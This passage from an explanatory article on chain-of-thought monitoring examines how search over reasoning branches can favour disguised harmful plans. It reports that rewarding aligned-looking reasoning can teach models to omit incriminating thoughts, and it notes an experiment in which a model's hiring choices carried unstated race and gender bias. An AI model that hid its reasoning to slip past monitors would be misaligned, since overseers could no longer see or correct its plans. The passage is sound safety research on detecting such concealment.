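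Comparing many chains can reveal a bias that isn't stated in any single chain. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in name and email address. Ethnicity and gender almost never come up in the reasoning in such tests. Yet across eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and those typical of White men. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

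An ordinary search tree is a poor substitute for these samples because the search extends the branches its evaluator scores highest, so it misrepresents what the model would usually do. Proper resampling takes a lot of compute. The solutions Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would mean an average of 14,400 per solution. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to real-time monitoring.

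### Does search favour reasoning that merely looks good?

An evaluator that reads the reasoning may reject a harmful plan when the model states it openly but keep the same plan when the model gives it an innocent explanation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 branches lead to a harmful action. The model states the harmful plan openly in 80 of them and disguises it in 20. If the evaluator discards 95% of the open ones and 10% of the disguised ones, 4 open and 18 disguised branches remain. The search has cut the number of harmful branches from 100 to 22, but 82% of those left are disguised, compared with 20% before, so the remaining harm is harder for another monitor to find.

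This is a form of over-optimisation, and the direct evidence for it comes from training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks aligned can teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI says it had shown this in earlier work. It therefore avoids grading chains of thought in training, but discovered that it had accidentally done so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis.

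Pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. This concern is relevant to methods that use trees to teach shorter reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) concludes that the harm isn't inevitable.

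Search could plausibly favour branches that conceal more, but this has not been tested directly. None of the search experiments described earlier reports whether the selected branches concealed more than the rejected ones. The closest evidence comes from *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), in which Creswell and Shanahan used a trained evaluator to guide beam search over reasoning steps. Search made the reasoning more accurate, so selection can favour reasoning that is better, not just reasoning that looks better. But they defined faithfulness as logical validity, and their tasks gave the model nothing to conceal. A hint test could measure the effect by comparing how often the model acknowledges the hint in the selected branches and in the full set.

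One reply to the argument is that search on a fixed model can only choose among things the model already writes, so it doesn't teach the model to hide anything. This reply no longer holds if developers train on the selected branches. Chain of preference optimisation is more likely than STAIR to teach the model to hide its reasoning, because the model judges the thoughts themselves. STAIR scores a step by the final answers it leads to, which puts less direct pressure on how the reasoning looks, though its later process reward model scores partial reasoning directly.

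Another reply is that the rejected branches remain in the log. In the example, 8% of the branches openly describe a harmful plan. A single chain would therefore contain such a plan 8% of the time, but at least one of ten independent branches would contain one 57% of the time, even if the search then selected a harmless-looking answer. This helps only if the program saves the branches it drops, the monitor reads them, and the monitor is different from the evaluator that selected among them.
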